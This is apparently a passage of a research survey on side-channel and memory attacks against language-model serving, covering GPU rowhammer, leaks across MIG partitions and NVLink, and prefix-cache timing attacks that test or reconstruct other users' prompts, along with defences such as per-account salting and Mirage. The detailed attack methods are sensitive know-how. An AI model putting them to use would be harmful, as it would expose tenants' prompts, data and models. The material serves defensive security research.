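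Passthrough limits the damage, because the attacker reaches only the driver in their own virtual machine, where they normally have root already. It is unknown whether GPUBreach works across a GPU's hardware partitions.

### Repairs beyond error correction

An operator can turn off unified memory, which moves data between host and GPU automatically. GPUBreach needs it to obtain small pages. But some software depends on unified memory, and turning it off probably wouldn't stop every attack, because GDDRHammer filled its page tables another way.

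NVIDIA could also change its driver to keep page tables permanently away from program data, or to put them in random places. Either change would have to allow for rows with consecutive addresses not always being physical neighbours. Hu and colleagues caused flips from rows up to 15 addresses away. The driver could also treat everything the GPU writes as untrusted and check it before use. That would not protect other tenants' data on the card, but it would close GPUBreach's route to the host and help against any other way of taking over a GPU.

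Fixing the underlying weakness requires new hardware. Memory chips could count how often each row is activated and refresh the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. A GPU could also store a cryptographic check value with each page-table entry and reject any entry that doesn't match. Researchers have designed both defences for ordinary processors, but nobody has measured how much either would slow a GPU.

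### Scrambling the layout of the weights

A provider can also prepare for the possibility that someone will read GPU memory, and make the weights harder to use. Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM, published in June 2026, for this purpose. It breaks up the orderly layout of the weights in three ways:

1. It shapes the traffic between host and GPU, so that an eavesdropper has less spare capacity for copying data out and gets a poorer recording.
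2. It shuffles the order of the layers, and the weights within each layer, so that the sequence of memory accesses no longer follows the structure of the model.
3. It scatters the pages that hold the weights across physical memory.

The model runs as before because its page tables still map each virtual address to the right place. A thief who copied the 70-billion-parameter model would get its roughly 67,000 pages in no obvious order. CloakLM works with vLLM and the widely used AI library PyTorch, and requires no new hardware or changes to GPU programs. Jain and colleagues tested it with Llama and Qwen models and describe its speed as near-native.

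Jain and colleagues considered three attackers: another machine on the same management network, another tenant's GPU on the same fast links, and a person who attaches a probe to the hardware. Each would obtain raw bytes without the tables that describe their layout. CloakLM does not protect against anyone who controls the host's operating system, the hypervisor or the firmware, or who can read the page tables or change the GPU programs. They aim to make theft harder, and acknowledge that such an attacker can defeat any defence that relies only on software and layout.

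GPUBreach falls into this last group. Its attacker can read all of GPU memory, including the victim's page tables, which list where every scattered page belongs. CloakLM would at most slow this attacker down. It rearranges only the weights, so a stolen KV cache would be as easy to read as before.

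## Sharing one GPU between tenants

Many models are too small to fill a data-centre GPU, so operators sometimes put several tenants on one chip. NVIDIA offers four ways to do this: time-slicing, Multi-Process Service, hardware partitions and virtual GPUs. In each, tenants still share some parts of the chip or its software, and a tenant can infer what a neighbour is running by measuring how those parts respond. This does not require the corrupted page table used in GPUBreach or the leftover data used in LeftoverLocals.

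### Four ways to share

By default, processes share a GPU by time-slicing. The GPU gives all its compute units to one process for a short turn and then switches to the next. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured a maximum turn of about 2 milliseconds on three desktop cards. A process that needs a tenth of the compute units still occupies all of them during its turn.

Multi-Process Service (MPS) avoids this waste by running several processes at once. They become clients of one server process and share its context, the set of memory mappings and other state that a running GPU program needs. A fatal fault in one client can therefore end all the others. MPS works only for CUDA programs, so a graphics program on the same GPU still takes turns with them.

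Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced with the A100 in 2020, divides a GPU's hardware into partitions. Each partition has its own compute units, its own part of the L2 cache (the large cache that all compute units normally share) and its own connection to a section of GPU memory. An H100 can have up to seven partitions. The smallest have about 10 GB of memory, which is too little to hold a model with 7 billion weights at 2 bytes per weight.

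Virtual GPUs (vGPUs) let virtual machines share a physical GPU. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) explains that a manager in the hypervisor gives each virtual machine a fixed share of GPU memory. Each machine has its own driver and appears to have its own GPU, but the machines take turns on the compute units. By default they compete for time on those units, though an operator can give them equal or fixed shares instead. An operator can also build virtual GPUs on top of MIG partitions.

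| Method | GPU memory | Compute units | Caches | Faults | Also in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Separate page tables, no fixed share | All of them, in turns | Common to all | Separate contexts, but a GPU reset stops everyone | Driver, scheduler, connection to the host |
| MPS | No hardware division | Common, at the same time | Common to all | One fatal fault can stop every client | Server context, driver, connection to the host |
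| MIG | A fixed section each | Divided | L2 cache divided | Meant to stay within one partition | Connection to the host, and the driver if tenants use containers |
| Virtual GPU without MIG | A fixed share each | All of them, in turns | Common to all | Separate drivers, but one physical GPU | Hypervisor's GPU manager, scheduler, connection to the host |

### How often strangers share a GPU

Jin and colleagues list Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr among the companies that rent out virtual machines with shared GPUs. The usual card is NVIDIA's A10, and each customer typically gets 4 to 12 GB of its memory. Uses of these machines include virtual desktops and games. The list shows that unrelated customers can share a GPU at well-known clouds, but not how often they do or how many of them run language models there.

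MIG is probably rare in large inference services. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) expect it mainly in lightly loaded deployments that answer one request at a time, because a service with many users needs more hardware. The model that reads the doctor's letter fills four H100s, so no other tenant shares its chips. But a clinic that runs its own small model in a rented partition could well share a GPU with another tenant.

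### Counters that cross a partition

MIG is the strictest of the four methods, so leaks across its partitions best show what sharing can protect. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found two such leaks on the GH200, an NVIDIA module that joins a 72-core processor to a GPU of the H100's generation.

The GPU in a GH200 can read host memory directly over a fast link. This helps when, for example, a KV cache outgrows GPU memory. But GPU memory is still faster, so the system moves data there if a GPU program uses it often enough:

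1. A hardware counter counts the GPU's accesses to a 2 MB region of host memory.
2. When the count reaches 256, the hardware notifies the GPU driver.
3. The driver moves the most recently used 64 KB page in that region to GPU memory.

There are far fewer counters than regions. When a program uses a region that has no counter, the hardware reassigns a counter from another region, whose count is lost.

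To find out whether tenants compete for these counters, the researchers ran two programs in different MIG partitions. The first accessed a page 254 times, then paused while the second accessed many other pages. The first then accessed its page two more times, which would move the page if its counter had survived. The page usually stayed where it was once the second program had accessed about 360 to 380 pages. The result was the same without MIG, so the partitions do not divide the counters.

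The GPU has fewer counters than this test suggests, because pages in the same 2 MB region share a counter. The researchers modified the driver so that pages kept their physical addresses, and found 256 counters in eight groups of 32. Together these can track 512 MB of host memory at a time. Each region belongs to one group, so a tenant can push out a neighbour's counter by using 32 regions from the right group.

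An ordinary program can't see physical addresses, so it can't tell which regions belong together. But Linux on the GH200 lets programs request memory in contiguous blocks of 512 MB. Each block contains 256 regions, which cover all 256 counters. The attacker can use such a block without the modified driver.

The second leak is in the GPU driver. On the GH200, tenants with separate MIG partitions run in containers that share a driver, because NVIDIA does not support virtual GPUs on Arm processors such as the GH200's. The driver handles a notification in several steps and may first have to finish a batch of page faults or wait for another operation to release a lock. On an idle system, a program can access a page another 20 to 30 times before the page moves, and more if a neighbour is starting GPU programs or allocating memory. By counting these extra accesses, the program can build a rough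 record of the neighbour's activity.

### What a tenant learns from the counters

Two cooperating programs can use either leak as a covert channel. In the first, the sender uses up the counters to send a 1 and stays idle to send a 0, and the receiver checks whether its own page has moved. This channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, or 15,500 with about 5% errors when the programs used two groups of counters at once. The channel through the driver reached about 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors, but it worked in only about half of the runs.

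At 8,500 bits per second, a program could send the 40 KB of text in a 10,000-token conversation in about 38 seconds, but sending 140 GB of model weights would take more than four years. The sender must already be able to read the data, so another tenant can steal it through a covert channel only if malicious software is running in the victim's partition. The channel is useful when that software cannot use the network.

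An attacker without an accomplice can use the leaks only as side channels. Nazaraliyev and colleagues recorded the delays that known programs caused and trained a classifier to identify programs from those delays. It identified which of 20 language models another tenant was running about 94% of the time, and was equally accurate with 25 sample GPU applications. It also recognised 25 programs that ran only on the CPU, with up to 89% accuracy, because their memory operations delayed the driver too.

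The classifier's accuracy depends on how closely the victim's machine resembles the attacker's. When trained on a GH200 in CloudLab, a research facility, it recognised 72% of the models running on a GH200 rented from the company Lambda. Random guessing would give 5%, so much of what the classifier learned still applied, but an attacker would do better to train it on a machine from the victim's provider.

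The researchers also estimated how many tokens a model processed, with a mean error of 4.6 tokens. This count covers the prompt and the answer together, although they describe it as the prompt's length. They tested one model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, on 20 prompts, run one at a time. The prompts had only 8 to 18 tokens, while the answers had 9 to 128, so the attack mostly measured the length of the answer.

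These experiments differ from a production service. The language models were small, and the classifier could choose only among models in its training data. The recordings show a GPU process starting, and the length estimate relies on a recognisable pattern as the process shuts down. An inference server usually keeps one process running for days, so these methods would probably reveal much less about it.

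None of the attacks recovered prompt text or model weights. The closest is an extension the researchers propose, in which an attacker could estimate, to within 5%, how often a victim uses a region of memory. It relies on the counters keeping their values when a program ends. In one test, a program accessed a page 128 times and quit. After it restarted and made another 128 accesses, the page moved, provided that another program had kept the GPU busy in between. Access counts could reveal more than delays do, but the researchers did not use them to recover any user's data.

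### NVIDIA's reply

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told the researchers it doesn't consider them a security issue. It reasoned that the leak is coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, the company's fast connection between chips.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that their attack doesn't require tenants to share a physical NVLink connection. They add that tenants of a machine with several GH200 modules can also delay each other through the driver. This is a good answer to NVIDIA's second reason, since the experiments found the leaks in counters and driver software. NVIDIA's first reason still holds. The attacks reveal only coarse information: the name of a model, the type of program or an approximate length.

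A company might not mind a stranger knowing that it runs a common open model, but a model tuned for one specialty can reveal what its owner uses it for. Knowing which model a tenant runs also helps an attacker prepare inputs that exploit the model's weaknesses. A tenant that chose MIG because it expected complete separation would also want to know about exceptions to it.

### A leak through the divided cache

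Gu and colleagues demonstrated a leak between MIG partitions on an ordinary H100, so the leak does not depend on the GH200's unusual design. It comes from the L2 cache, even though MIG divides that cache.

On an H100 split into partitions, an attacker can tell when a neighbour starts GPU programs by timing thousands of reads in parallel. The leak comes from memory barriers, which are instructions that make a program wait until its earlier reads and writes have finished. The driver issues barriers whenever a process starts a GPU program, and their effects reach the cache sections of every partition, where they slow down one type of read by about 0.7%.

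A single request to the language model GPT-Neo 1.3B starts about 19,000 GPU kernels. The timing of these starts differs between models, and a classifier used it to tell 20 models apart with an F1 score of 94%. The F1 score drops when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms, and 100% is perfect.

The rhythm also changes when the model finishes reading the prompt and begins to write, so the attacker can time the writing and infer the number of tokens. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens from GPT-Neo, Gu and colleagues got the exact number 97.4% of the time. This is a better result than PAGE404's, and the attack doesn't rely on detecting when a process starts or stops. However, it only works if the model answers one request at a time. If the server handles several together, the attacker may see when each answer ends but can't tell which prompt it belongs to.

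The attack also worked on the H200. The attack on language models failed on the older A100 and A30 because starting a GPU program doesn't trigger barriers on them, although two cooperating programs could still communicate. According to Gu and colleagues, earlier research showed a different flaw in the A100's generation, where MIG left one cache of page-table lookups undivided. NVIDIA says it has fixed this in the H100's generation.

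### Measuring a neighbour's turns

When tenants take turns on a GPU, one can infer another's activity from how long its own program has to wait. Kim and colleagues built an attack from an empty loop that needs 2.5 milliseconds of GPU time. A turn lasts at most about 2.1 milliseconds, so the GPU interrupts the loop once and gives the other tenant a turn before the loop finishes. If the other tenant uses 0.5 milliseconds, the loop takes about 3.2 milliseconds in total, including 0.2 milliseconds of overhead. Repeating the loop produces a list of the other tenant's turns.

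The researchers used such lists to identify which of 20 image-recognition models a neighbour was training, with an average F1 score of 94%. They call this model recovery, but the attacker only picks from a set of known designs and gets none of the weights. In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) used the same measurement on an A100 to infer with 94% accuracy which of two confidential approval settings an AI agent was following, though such frequent measurement roughly tripled the agent's response time.

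MPS lets CUDA programs run without taking turns, which removes this particular signal. It doesn't help a graphics program, which still takes turns with the rest. With MPS on, Kim and colleagues identified, about 94% of the time, which of 200 websites a neighbour's browser was displaying.

Virtual GPUs without MIG also take turns on the hardware. Jin and colleagues exploited the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache of recent page-table lookups that can keep entries from one turn to the next. The attacker fills the TLB with its own lookups, lets the neighbour take its turn, and then checks which entries are gone. Each missing entry indicates roughly which addresses the neighbour used.

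At first the attackers didn't have enough memory to do this. CUDA programs on a virtual GPU get 2 MB pages, and each TLB entry covers 16 neighbouring pages. The A10's largest TLB has 256 sets of 8 entries, so filling it takes

256 × 8 × 16 × 2 MB = 64 GB

which is far more than a customer's 4 to 12 GB. Jin and colleagues discovered that memory requested through Vulkan, a graphics interface, comes in 64 KB pages and keeps that size when a CUDA program uses it. With those pages, 2 GB is enough.

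Researchers could identify, with up to 91% accuracy, the websites that another tenant on the same GPU viewed on a virtual desktop. In the game Counter-Strike 2, they detected opponents hidden from view. NVIDIA concluded in March 2025 that this was not a bug, but said that newer GPUs would better separate the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which caches memory address translations.

### Leaks between whole GPUs

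Tenants who each have their own GPU can still affect one another through the connections between GPUs. Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, timed their own transfers over NVLink, which slow down when another program uses the same link. Two cooperating programs on different GPUs exchanged about 70,600 bits per second this way, more than four times the best rate in PAGE404, with an error rate of 4.8%.

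The researchers also read NVIDIA's performance counters, which on these GPUs record the total traffic on a link, including that of other programs. Using both the timings and the counters, they identified which of 18 applications was running, with an F1 score of up to 97.8%. Timing alone gave almost the same result on two GPUs, but only 73% on the eight-GPU Google machine.

A newer driver can restrict the counters to administrators, but this doesn't protect virtual machines from each other, because cloud customers usually choose their own driver and can install an old one. In the paper's test, a spy program in one virtual machine recognised which of 50 cartoon characters another was drawing, with an F1 score of about 89%.

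Zhang and colleagues rented a single Google machine with four GPUs and created both virtual machines inside it. The test therefore shows that the hardware leaks information across virtual machines, but it is not evidence that Google places unrelated customers on linked GPUs. The GPUs were from the older P100 and V100 generations, and the researchers left later versions of NVLink for future work.

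GPUs with no link between them may still share host memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes an attacker who repeatedly reads host memory from one GPU while a language model runs on another. The reads take longer while the model is generating text. The attacker uses the length of this slow period to infer how long the answer is or whether the model refused to answer.

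### Comparing the defences

Giving each tenant a whole GPU removes the most leaks, because the attacker no longer shares the L2 cache, TLB, access counters or time slices with other tenants. As with passthrough, the drawback is that hardware can sit idle. Some leaks remain. The operator must also disable links between different tenants' GPUs, and only a separate machine for each tenant fully protects against timing attacks through host memory.

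MIG has less overhead, and Kim and colleagues recommend it because tenants in different partitions don't wait for each other, which stops attacks that measure turns on the GPU. It doesn't stop attacks that use the H100's memory barriers or the GH200's counters. Partitioning those counters would need new hardware. If each of seven tenants received one group of 32 counters, the group could track only 64 MB of host memory at a time, so programs might lose their counts more often and wait longer for data to move. Nazaraliyev and colleagues do not estimate these effects. The driver would also have to be divided. Virtual GPUs give each tenant its own driver, but Nazaraliyev and colleagues warn that this might only shift the delays to the manager in the hypervisor.

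When tenants take turns on the GPU, the operator can make every turn the same length, so an attacker learns nothing from measuring it. But if a tenant needs only a quarter of its turn, the GPU sits idle for the rest, which wouldn't happen with flexible turns.

Coarser timers are easier to introduce, but the evidence that they work is weak. Zhang and colleagues limited the NVLink counters to one reading per second, and the spy still identified the cartoon characters with an F1 score above 40%, compared with 2% for guessing. Timing alone, without any counters, gave more than 83%. Blocking precise clocks would make it harder for programmers to measure their own code, and an attacker can build a substitute, for example from a program that only counts.

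Noise weakens these attacks but doesn't reliably stop them. When Gu and colleagues added one or two other busy tenants to the H100, the capacity of their covert channel fell from 1,570 bits per second to between 770 and 1,300. In the experiments where tenants took turns on the GPU, the F1 score fell to 86% when the background activity matched what the attacker had practised with. When it didn't match, the score fell to 50% in the worst case, which is still ten times better than guessing among 20 models.

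A tenant can also deliberately add noise. Gu and colleagues suggest renting a second partition that issues memory barriers at random, though the tenant then pays for hardware that does no useful work. Putting the barriers in the model's own code avoids the extra rent but would slow the model considerably. The tenant could instead merge the model's many short GPU programs into a few long ones, which leaves fewer program starts to observe and can make the model faster. Merging them takes a lot of engineering, especially where the code depends on NVIDIA's closed libraries.

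Busy servers already handle several requests together, which hides the length of each answer without extra work. This requires simultaneous requests, so a clinic with one user at a time can't rely on it. A large service can, but its users share an inference server, where the time a reply takes can reveal what other people have asked.

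## Prompt caches shared between tenants

Many prompts begin with the same text. For example, a service that summarises medical letters puts the same instructions in front of every letter. Inference servers save computation by keeping the KV cache for such openings and reusing it when a later prompt starts the same way, a technique known as prefix caching. If the server reuses one customer's cache for another, the second customer gets a faster reply and can conclude that somebody has recently sent the same text. An attacker needs only an ordinary account and a way to time replies, whereas the side channels in GPU hardware require running code on the victim's machine.

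### How a server recognises a prompt

*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes how vLLM labels its cache blocks, which hold 16 tokens each. The server hashes each block's tokens together with the previous block's label. A hash turns any input into a short number, and two different inputs practically never give the same one. Two blocks therefore have the same label only if all the text up to that point is identical. The whole text must match because a token's cached numbers depend on everything before it.

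When a prompt arrives, the server works out the labels of its blocks and looks them up in order until one is missing. It reuses the blocks it found and computes the rest. Suppose the doctor's prompt has 1,000 tokens of instructions and a letter of 600 tokens, which makes 100 blocks. If another customer has sent the same instructions with a different letter, the first 62 blocks match and the server computes the remaining 608 tokens. If somebody has sent the same letter too, almost nothing is left to compute.

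The difference is easy to measure on a quiet server. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) timed a 7-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA A100. The reply began after 149.6 milliseconds when a 2,119-token opening was new, and after 32.8 milliseconds when it was cached. Shorter openings save less time, so they are harder to detect. At 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds.

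On some commercial services, an attacker does not need to time responses to detect reused tokens, because the services charge less for them, up to 95% less at OpenAI, and report their number with each reply.

Blocks stay in memory after a request ends, until the server needs the space. According to Sun and Xiao, providers describe retention times from about five minutes to 24 hours, so the attacker may be checking long after the victim's request has ended.

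### Testing a known text and reconstructing an unknown one

An attacker who already has a text can test with a single request whether somebody has recently sent it. A competitor with a leaked copy of a company's confidential instructions could check whether they are genuine and in use. Someone with a copy of the patient's letter could learn whether it was recently sent to the service. The test doesn't reveal who sent the text.

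Reconstructing an unknown text takes many such tests. The attacker starts from a known opening, guesses what comes next, and keeps the guess that extends the match. The difficulty depends largely on the block size. With 16-token blocks, the attacker sees no change until all 16 tokens are right. Addagada puts the number of possible blocks at about 10<sup>83</sup> for a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens.

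Forms and templates remove most of that protection. If an application's prompts always ask for one account's transactions for one month, the attacker knows everything except the eight-digit account number and the month. For a given month there are 10<sup>8</sup> possible blocks, but the attacker can check a particular account with one request. The attacker must still know every other token in the block, because one wrong token changes the label.

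The server also caches the attacker's own guesses, so a wrong guess sent twice produces a match the second time. An attacker can therefore test each guess only once, unless they wait for the server to discard the cached prompt or compare the result with a control.

### The early attacks

Three attacks published in 2024 and 2025 showed that reconstruction could work, each under particular conditions.

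EarlyBird measures how long the first token of the reply takes to arrive after each guess. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, reports that EarlyBird's classifier recognised 99% of cached openings and mistook 0.3% of the others for cached ones. Most guesses are wrong, so false matches add up. If the errors are independent, 100 wrong guesses produce at least one false match about 26% of the time. Sun and Xiao report that the attack needs about 113 queries per token, with a predictor trained to put likely guesses first. Addagada says token-by-token recovery relied on single-token cache blocks, a setting that vLLM has since removed.

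PromptPeek tests guesses about another user's prompt by observing the order in which replies return. Some servers can be set to serve the request with the longest cached opening first, so a correct guess is answered before the dummy requests that the attacker has sent around it. All ten inference engines that Sun and Xiao surveyed serve requests in order of arrival by default, which defeats this method. PromptPeek also recovered shorter prompts when more than about 200 users were active, because the server ran short of memory and discarded the victim's cached blocks sooner.

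InputSnatch attacks prompts built from a known template by filling in the missing fields. In its medical setting, it extracted 62% of the targets exactly. Addagada specifies that these targets were diseases and that the rate for symptom descriptions was 13.5%.

The results also depend on the model's size. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) repeated EarlyBird on a server that handled one request at a time. EarlyBird recovered 92.4% of its targets from a model with 14 billion parameters, but only 6.2% from one with 1.8 billion. A small model processes a prompt so quickly that the time saved by caching is too small to distinguish from noise.

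### How load hides the faster reply

Abu Bakar measured the timing signal on a shared server in everyday use. The server ran vLLM with an 8-billion-parameter model and handled real users' requests throughout the test. The study reports the signal as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average cached and uncached times, measured in standard deviations.

Without artificial load, d was 0.78. It fell to 0.21 with two artificial clients sending requests. The share of pairs in which the cached request was faster fell from 79% to 63%, where chance alone would give 50%. Increasing the number of clients from two to eight made no statistically detectable difference, so most of the loss came as soon as the server had steady competing work. On a second vLLM installation, spread over two GPUs, d fell similarly, from 3.42 to 0.51. Two trials with SGLang were inconclusive.

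The timing signal is harder to detect on a busy server because each request waits for other users' work and shares the GPU with it, and this delay varies by more than the time the cache saves. Results from quiet servers therefore overstate what a timing attack could do in production. Abu Bakar does not call load a defence, since it weakens the signal without removing it and an attacker can wait until the server is quiet.

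### Reading a match from unrelated requests

In November 2026, Sun and Xiao published an attack that works on busy servers because it measures how a guess affects the requests queued behind it, rather than how long the guess itself takes.

In each processing step, an inference server takes requests from the queue in order, up to a fixed number of tokens, runs them through the model together, and releases the results. vLLM's limit is 2,048 tokens per step on the L40S GPU that Sun and Xiao used for most tests. Because the server never pauses while requests are waiting, skipping part of one prompt lets it start every request behind it sooner.

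In the paper's example, the attacker sends a text that may be cached, called the probe, followed by 16 unrelated requests called listeners. When 1,024 tokens of the probe were cached, the GPU skipped about 68 milliseconds of work. All 16 listeners finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier, which reduced their combined waiting time by about 1.1 seconds.

The attacker can enlarge the small time saving from a cached block by choosing the lengths of the requests. Suppose each step processes 2,048 tokens and the probe contains one 16-token block that may be cached. The rest of the probe and the first listener together fill one step, and each later listener has 2,048 tokens. If the block is cached, each listener finishes exactly at the end of a step. If it isn't, the 16 extra tokens push the last 16 tokens of every listener into the next step, so every listener needs one more step. In a test with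 eight listeners, a match made the first seven finish 156 to 162 milliseconds earlier, the length of a full step, and the last about 30 milliseconds earlier.

Sun and Xiao measure success by the attacker's advantage:

advantage = P(attacker answers "cached" when the text is cached) − P(attacker answers "cached" when it is not)

An attacker's advantage is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test. An attacker who answers "cached" for 99% of cached texts and 1% of uncached texts has an advantage of 0.98. In the 16-token test, the advantage was 0.987 using the listeners and 0.07 using the probe's own reply time.

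#### Counting steps on a busy server

On a busy server, other customers' requests take up part of each step, so the attacker can't rely on finishing times. Instead, they send listeners before and after the probe, each asking for a single token of output. Listeners that finish in the same step get their replies at the same moment, so the attacker can tell from these groups where each step ended and how many of their own tokens it held. The listeners before the probe establish the pattern. If the probe isn't cached, its extra tokens take up room, and the next step ends earlier in the attacker's sequence than the pattern predicts. A long wait in the queue delays all the replies but doesn't change how they are grouped.

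Testing a 1,024-token text takes 52 requests and a 256-token text takes 176. The main requirement is that nobody else's request joins the queue in the middle. At half of the test server's capacity, other users sent about 2.27 requests per second. The critical part of the attack lasts about 98 milliseconds if the attacker sends 655 requests per second, so the chance of no interruption is

e<sup>−2.27 × 0.098</sup> ≈ 0.80

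The attack did better than this suggests, because most interruptions don't change the answer.

Sun and Xiao replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud on one server running Llama-3.1-8B. A single probe with its listeners reached an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, with the server at up to half its capacity. In their first run, the advantage for 256-token texts was only 0.50 to 0.94. They corrected a flaw in the sequence of requests, settled on the new design before collecting more data, and then repeated that experiment without further changes.

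The same experiments confirm Abu Bakar's finding about reply times. For a 1,024-token text on the loaded server, the probe's own reply time gave an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19. In one run, the median reply time changed by 1 to 16 milliseconds, while the standard deviation was 43 to 91 milliseconds. However, load does not protect against an attacker who counts steps.

#### Where the attack weakens

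At three-quarters of capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, mainly because the server sometimes ran out of memory and discarded the victim's text. This also happened with a 70-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, where the advantage was at least 0.98 at a quarter of capacity but only about 0.45 at half, partly because the attacker's own requests filled the memory.

Large services spread requests over many servers. If a router sends each request to the server that has already cached the beginning of its text, the attacker's probe goes to the server that holds the victim's text. With four servers, the attacker's advantage was at least 0.90 for 4,096-token texts and 0.60 to 0.71 for 1,024-token texts. If the router ignores the cache, a single probe usually reaches a server that doesn't hold the victim's text, and its advantage with four servers was at most 0.11. Ignoring the cache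 also means that honest customers find their text in it less often.

A positive result can still mislead when matches are rare. From the observed error rates, Sun and Xiao calculate that a positive is right at least 62% of the time if one candidate in 100 is cached, but this lower bound falls to 14% if one in 1,000 is. The attack is most useful to someone with a short list of likely candidates. In one test, a victim queried a system that looks up documents, and the attacker knew when the victim did so. In 85% to 97% of cases, the attacker identified which of four passages the system had retrieved.

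Sun and Xiao tested only known texts and didn't reconstruct unknown prompts. They ran their tests on their own servers rather than a commercial service.

### Separate caches and their cost

The direct remedy is a separate cache for each account. The server adds a secret value, called a salt, when it computes the first block's label. Since every label depends on the one before, the salt changes all of them, and the labels of two accounts with different salts never match. vLLM accepts a salt with each request. Addagada's system, KVGov, derives it from a server secret and the user's identity, so one customer can't forge another's salt. The calculation takes about a microsecond.

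In Addagada's simulation, salting cut the success rate of the three early attacks from 100% to zero. Addagada acknowledges that both figures follow from how the simulation works. The hardware tests measured the leak without salting. The better argument for salting is that it leaves the attacker with no label that could match.

With separate caches, the server repeats work because it has to compute and store a copy of the same prompt openings for every account. In Yan and Zhang's test with an 8-billion-parameter model, a server with separate caches reached its limit at about 14 requests per second. When 24 requests arrived per second, a server with a shared cache completed about 1.6 times as many as one with separate caches.

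*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) modelled the price of input tokens for 5,713 chat requests that followed long public instructions for AI agents. Fully separating tenants' caches cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as sharing them. These prompts favour sharing because most of their text is the same for everyone.

Both teams propose adding the salt later, where the public text ends and the private text begins. In Sun and colleagues' model, this added only 1.7% to 2.5% overhead. Addagada estimates that a prompt with 2,000 shared and 119 private tokens would keep 93% of the time saved, because the server would compute 8 blocks instead of 133. But the operator must be certain where the private text begins, and an attacker can still test whether somebody uses the public part.

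### Defences that keep a common cache

Other designs try to keep one cache for everyone and limit what it reveals.

SafeKV keeps each new block private until a detector classifies it as harmless. Abu Bakar cites results showing that SafeKV stopped more than 94% of attacks on average and, on a model with 235 billion parameters, cut the extra delay before the first token from about 50% to 12%. Its protection depends on the detector's accuracy, and attackers can still test any text that SafeKV releases for sharing.

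CacheSolidarity records which account created each cache block. It lets another account use the block once, then flags it and cuts later matches short. A test needs only one match, so Sun and Xiao could detect that match with an advantage of about 0.98. An attacker could also read the flags, with an advantage of at least 0.97, because they change how much of a later request matches.

KVGov can also add random delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. These delays nearly stopped a simulated PromptPeek but had no effect on a simulated InputSnatch. The PromptPeek simulation compared reply times, however, whereas the real attack uses the order in which replies arrive. Random delay fails against the listeners because each of them carries the same signal. Averaging 16 replies reduces 20 milliseconds of independent noise to 5, far less than the 68-millisecond shift in the earlier example.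 Sun and Xiao added the same noise to their recordings from the loaded server, and the advantage stayed above 0.98. To reduce it to 0.1 on an idle server, they needed average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply, depending on the test.

Mirage instead responds to behaviour, counting how many different continuations a user tries after a sensitive opening. Replies to the first continuation arrive at normal speed. If another follows quickly, Mirage holds back replies until an uncached request would almost certainly have finished, and it delays every token in the stream by the same amount. The GPU processes other requests in the meantime. In Yan and Zhang's tests, EarlyBird's success on the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 92.4% to 0.2%, while delays for ordinary public prompts hardly changed.

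| Defence | Still open to an attacker | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Salt for each account | Users within one account | No reuse between accounts |
| Salt after the public text | Tests of the public text | Deciding where private text begins |
| SafeKV | Any text judged harmless | Running the detector, and lost reuse of sensitive text |
| CacheSolidarity | The first match, and the flags | Less reuse after the first match |
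| Random delay | Nearly everything, unless delays are very long | Slower replies for everyone |
| Mirage | The first guess, and probably its effect on other requests | Slower replies once a user tries several continuations |

### Why a visible benefit is also a signal

Sun and Xiao prove that no timing trick can avoid this trade-off. Suppose a provider has hidden its cache so well that no attacker within its rate limits gains an advantage of more than ε from one shared text. Now consider an honest customer who benefits because k other accounts have sent the same text. The theorem says that

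average benefit ≤ R × k × ε

where R is the range of whatever the customer cares about. If that is the waiting time and requests are cut off after 10 seconds, R is 10 seconds. With five other accounts and an advantage of at most 0.001, caching can save the customer at most 50 milliseconds on average. If ε is zero, so is the benefit.

The proof removes the sharing one account at a time, replacing the shared text in that account's requests with new random text. The customer counts as a possible attacker, so by assumption each replacement changes the probability of anything they can observe by at most ε. After k replacements, nobody else has sent the text, and those probabilities have changed by at most k × ε in total. The average of a quantity whose values span a range of R has therefore changed by at most R × k × ε.

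The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The customer who benefits stays within the same rate limits as the attacker.
- The attacker doesn't use the accounts whose text is shared.
- Those accounts fix the length of their replies in advance, and what the replies contain doesn't affect when they send their next requests or how long these are.
- The time a step takes depends on the number and length of the requests, and the content makes no difference. This excludes mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens through different parts of the model. The attack itself also worked on one of these.

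ε is also a worst case over all traffic, including an idle server. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a cache that leaks little at busy times and still saves customers a good deal. It rules out a cache that helps its customers and never leaks.

#### Mirage's proof

Yan and Zhang also prove that once Mirage is delaying replies, no analysis of a probe's reply stream can distinguish a match from a miss with an advantage greater than a small gap, which they measured at about 0.06. The proof assumes that every guess falls under the same monitored opening, that the delay makes the time to the first token nearly equal for matches and misses, and that the gaps between later tokens add no information.

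The two theorems are compatible because they cover different observations. Yan and Zhang's covers the reply to the probe, while Sun and Xiao's covers everything an attacker can observe, including the attacker's other requests. Mirage's higher throughput comes from giving the saved GPU time to those other requests. Listeners with unrelated text outside the monitored opening would finish early without triggering any delay. Sun and Xiao tested an idealised defence that makes the probe look exactly like a miss and leaves the queue unchanged, and the listeners still had an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99. Sun and Xiao didn't test Mirage, but the same attack would probably work against it.

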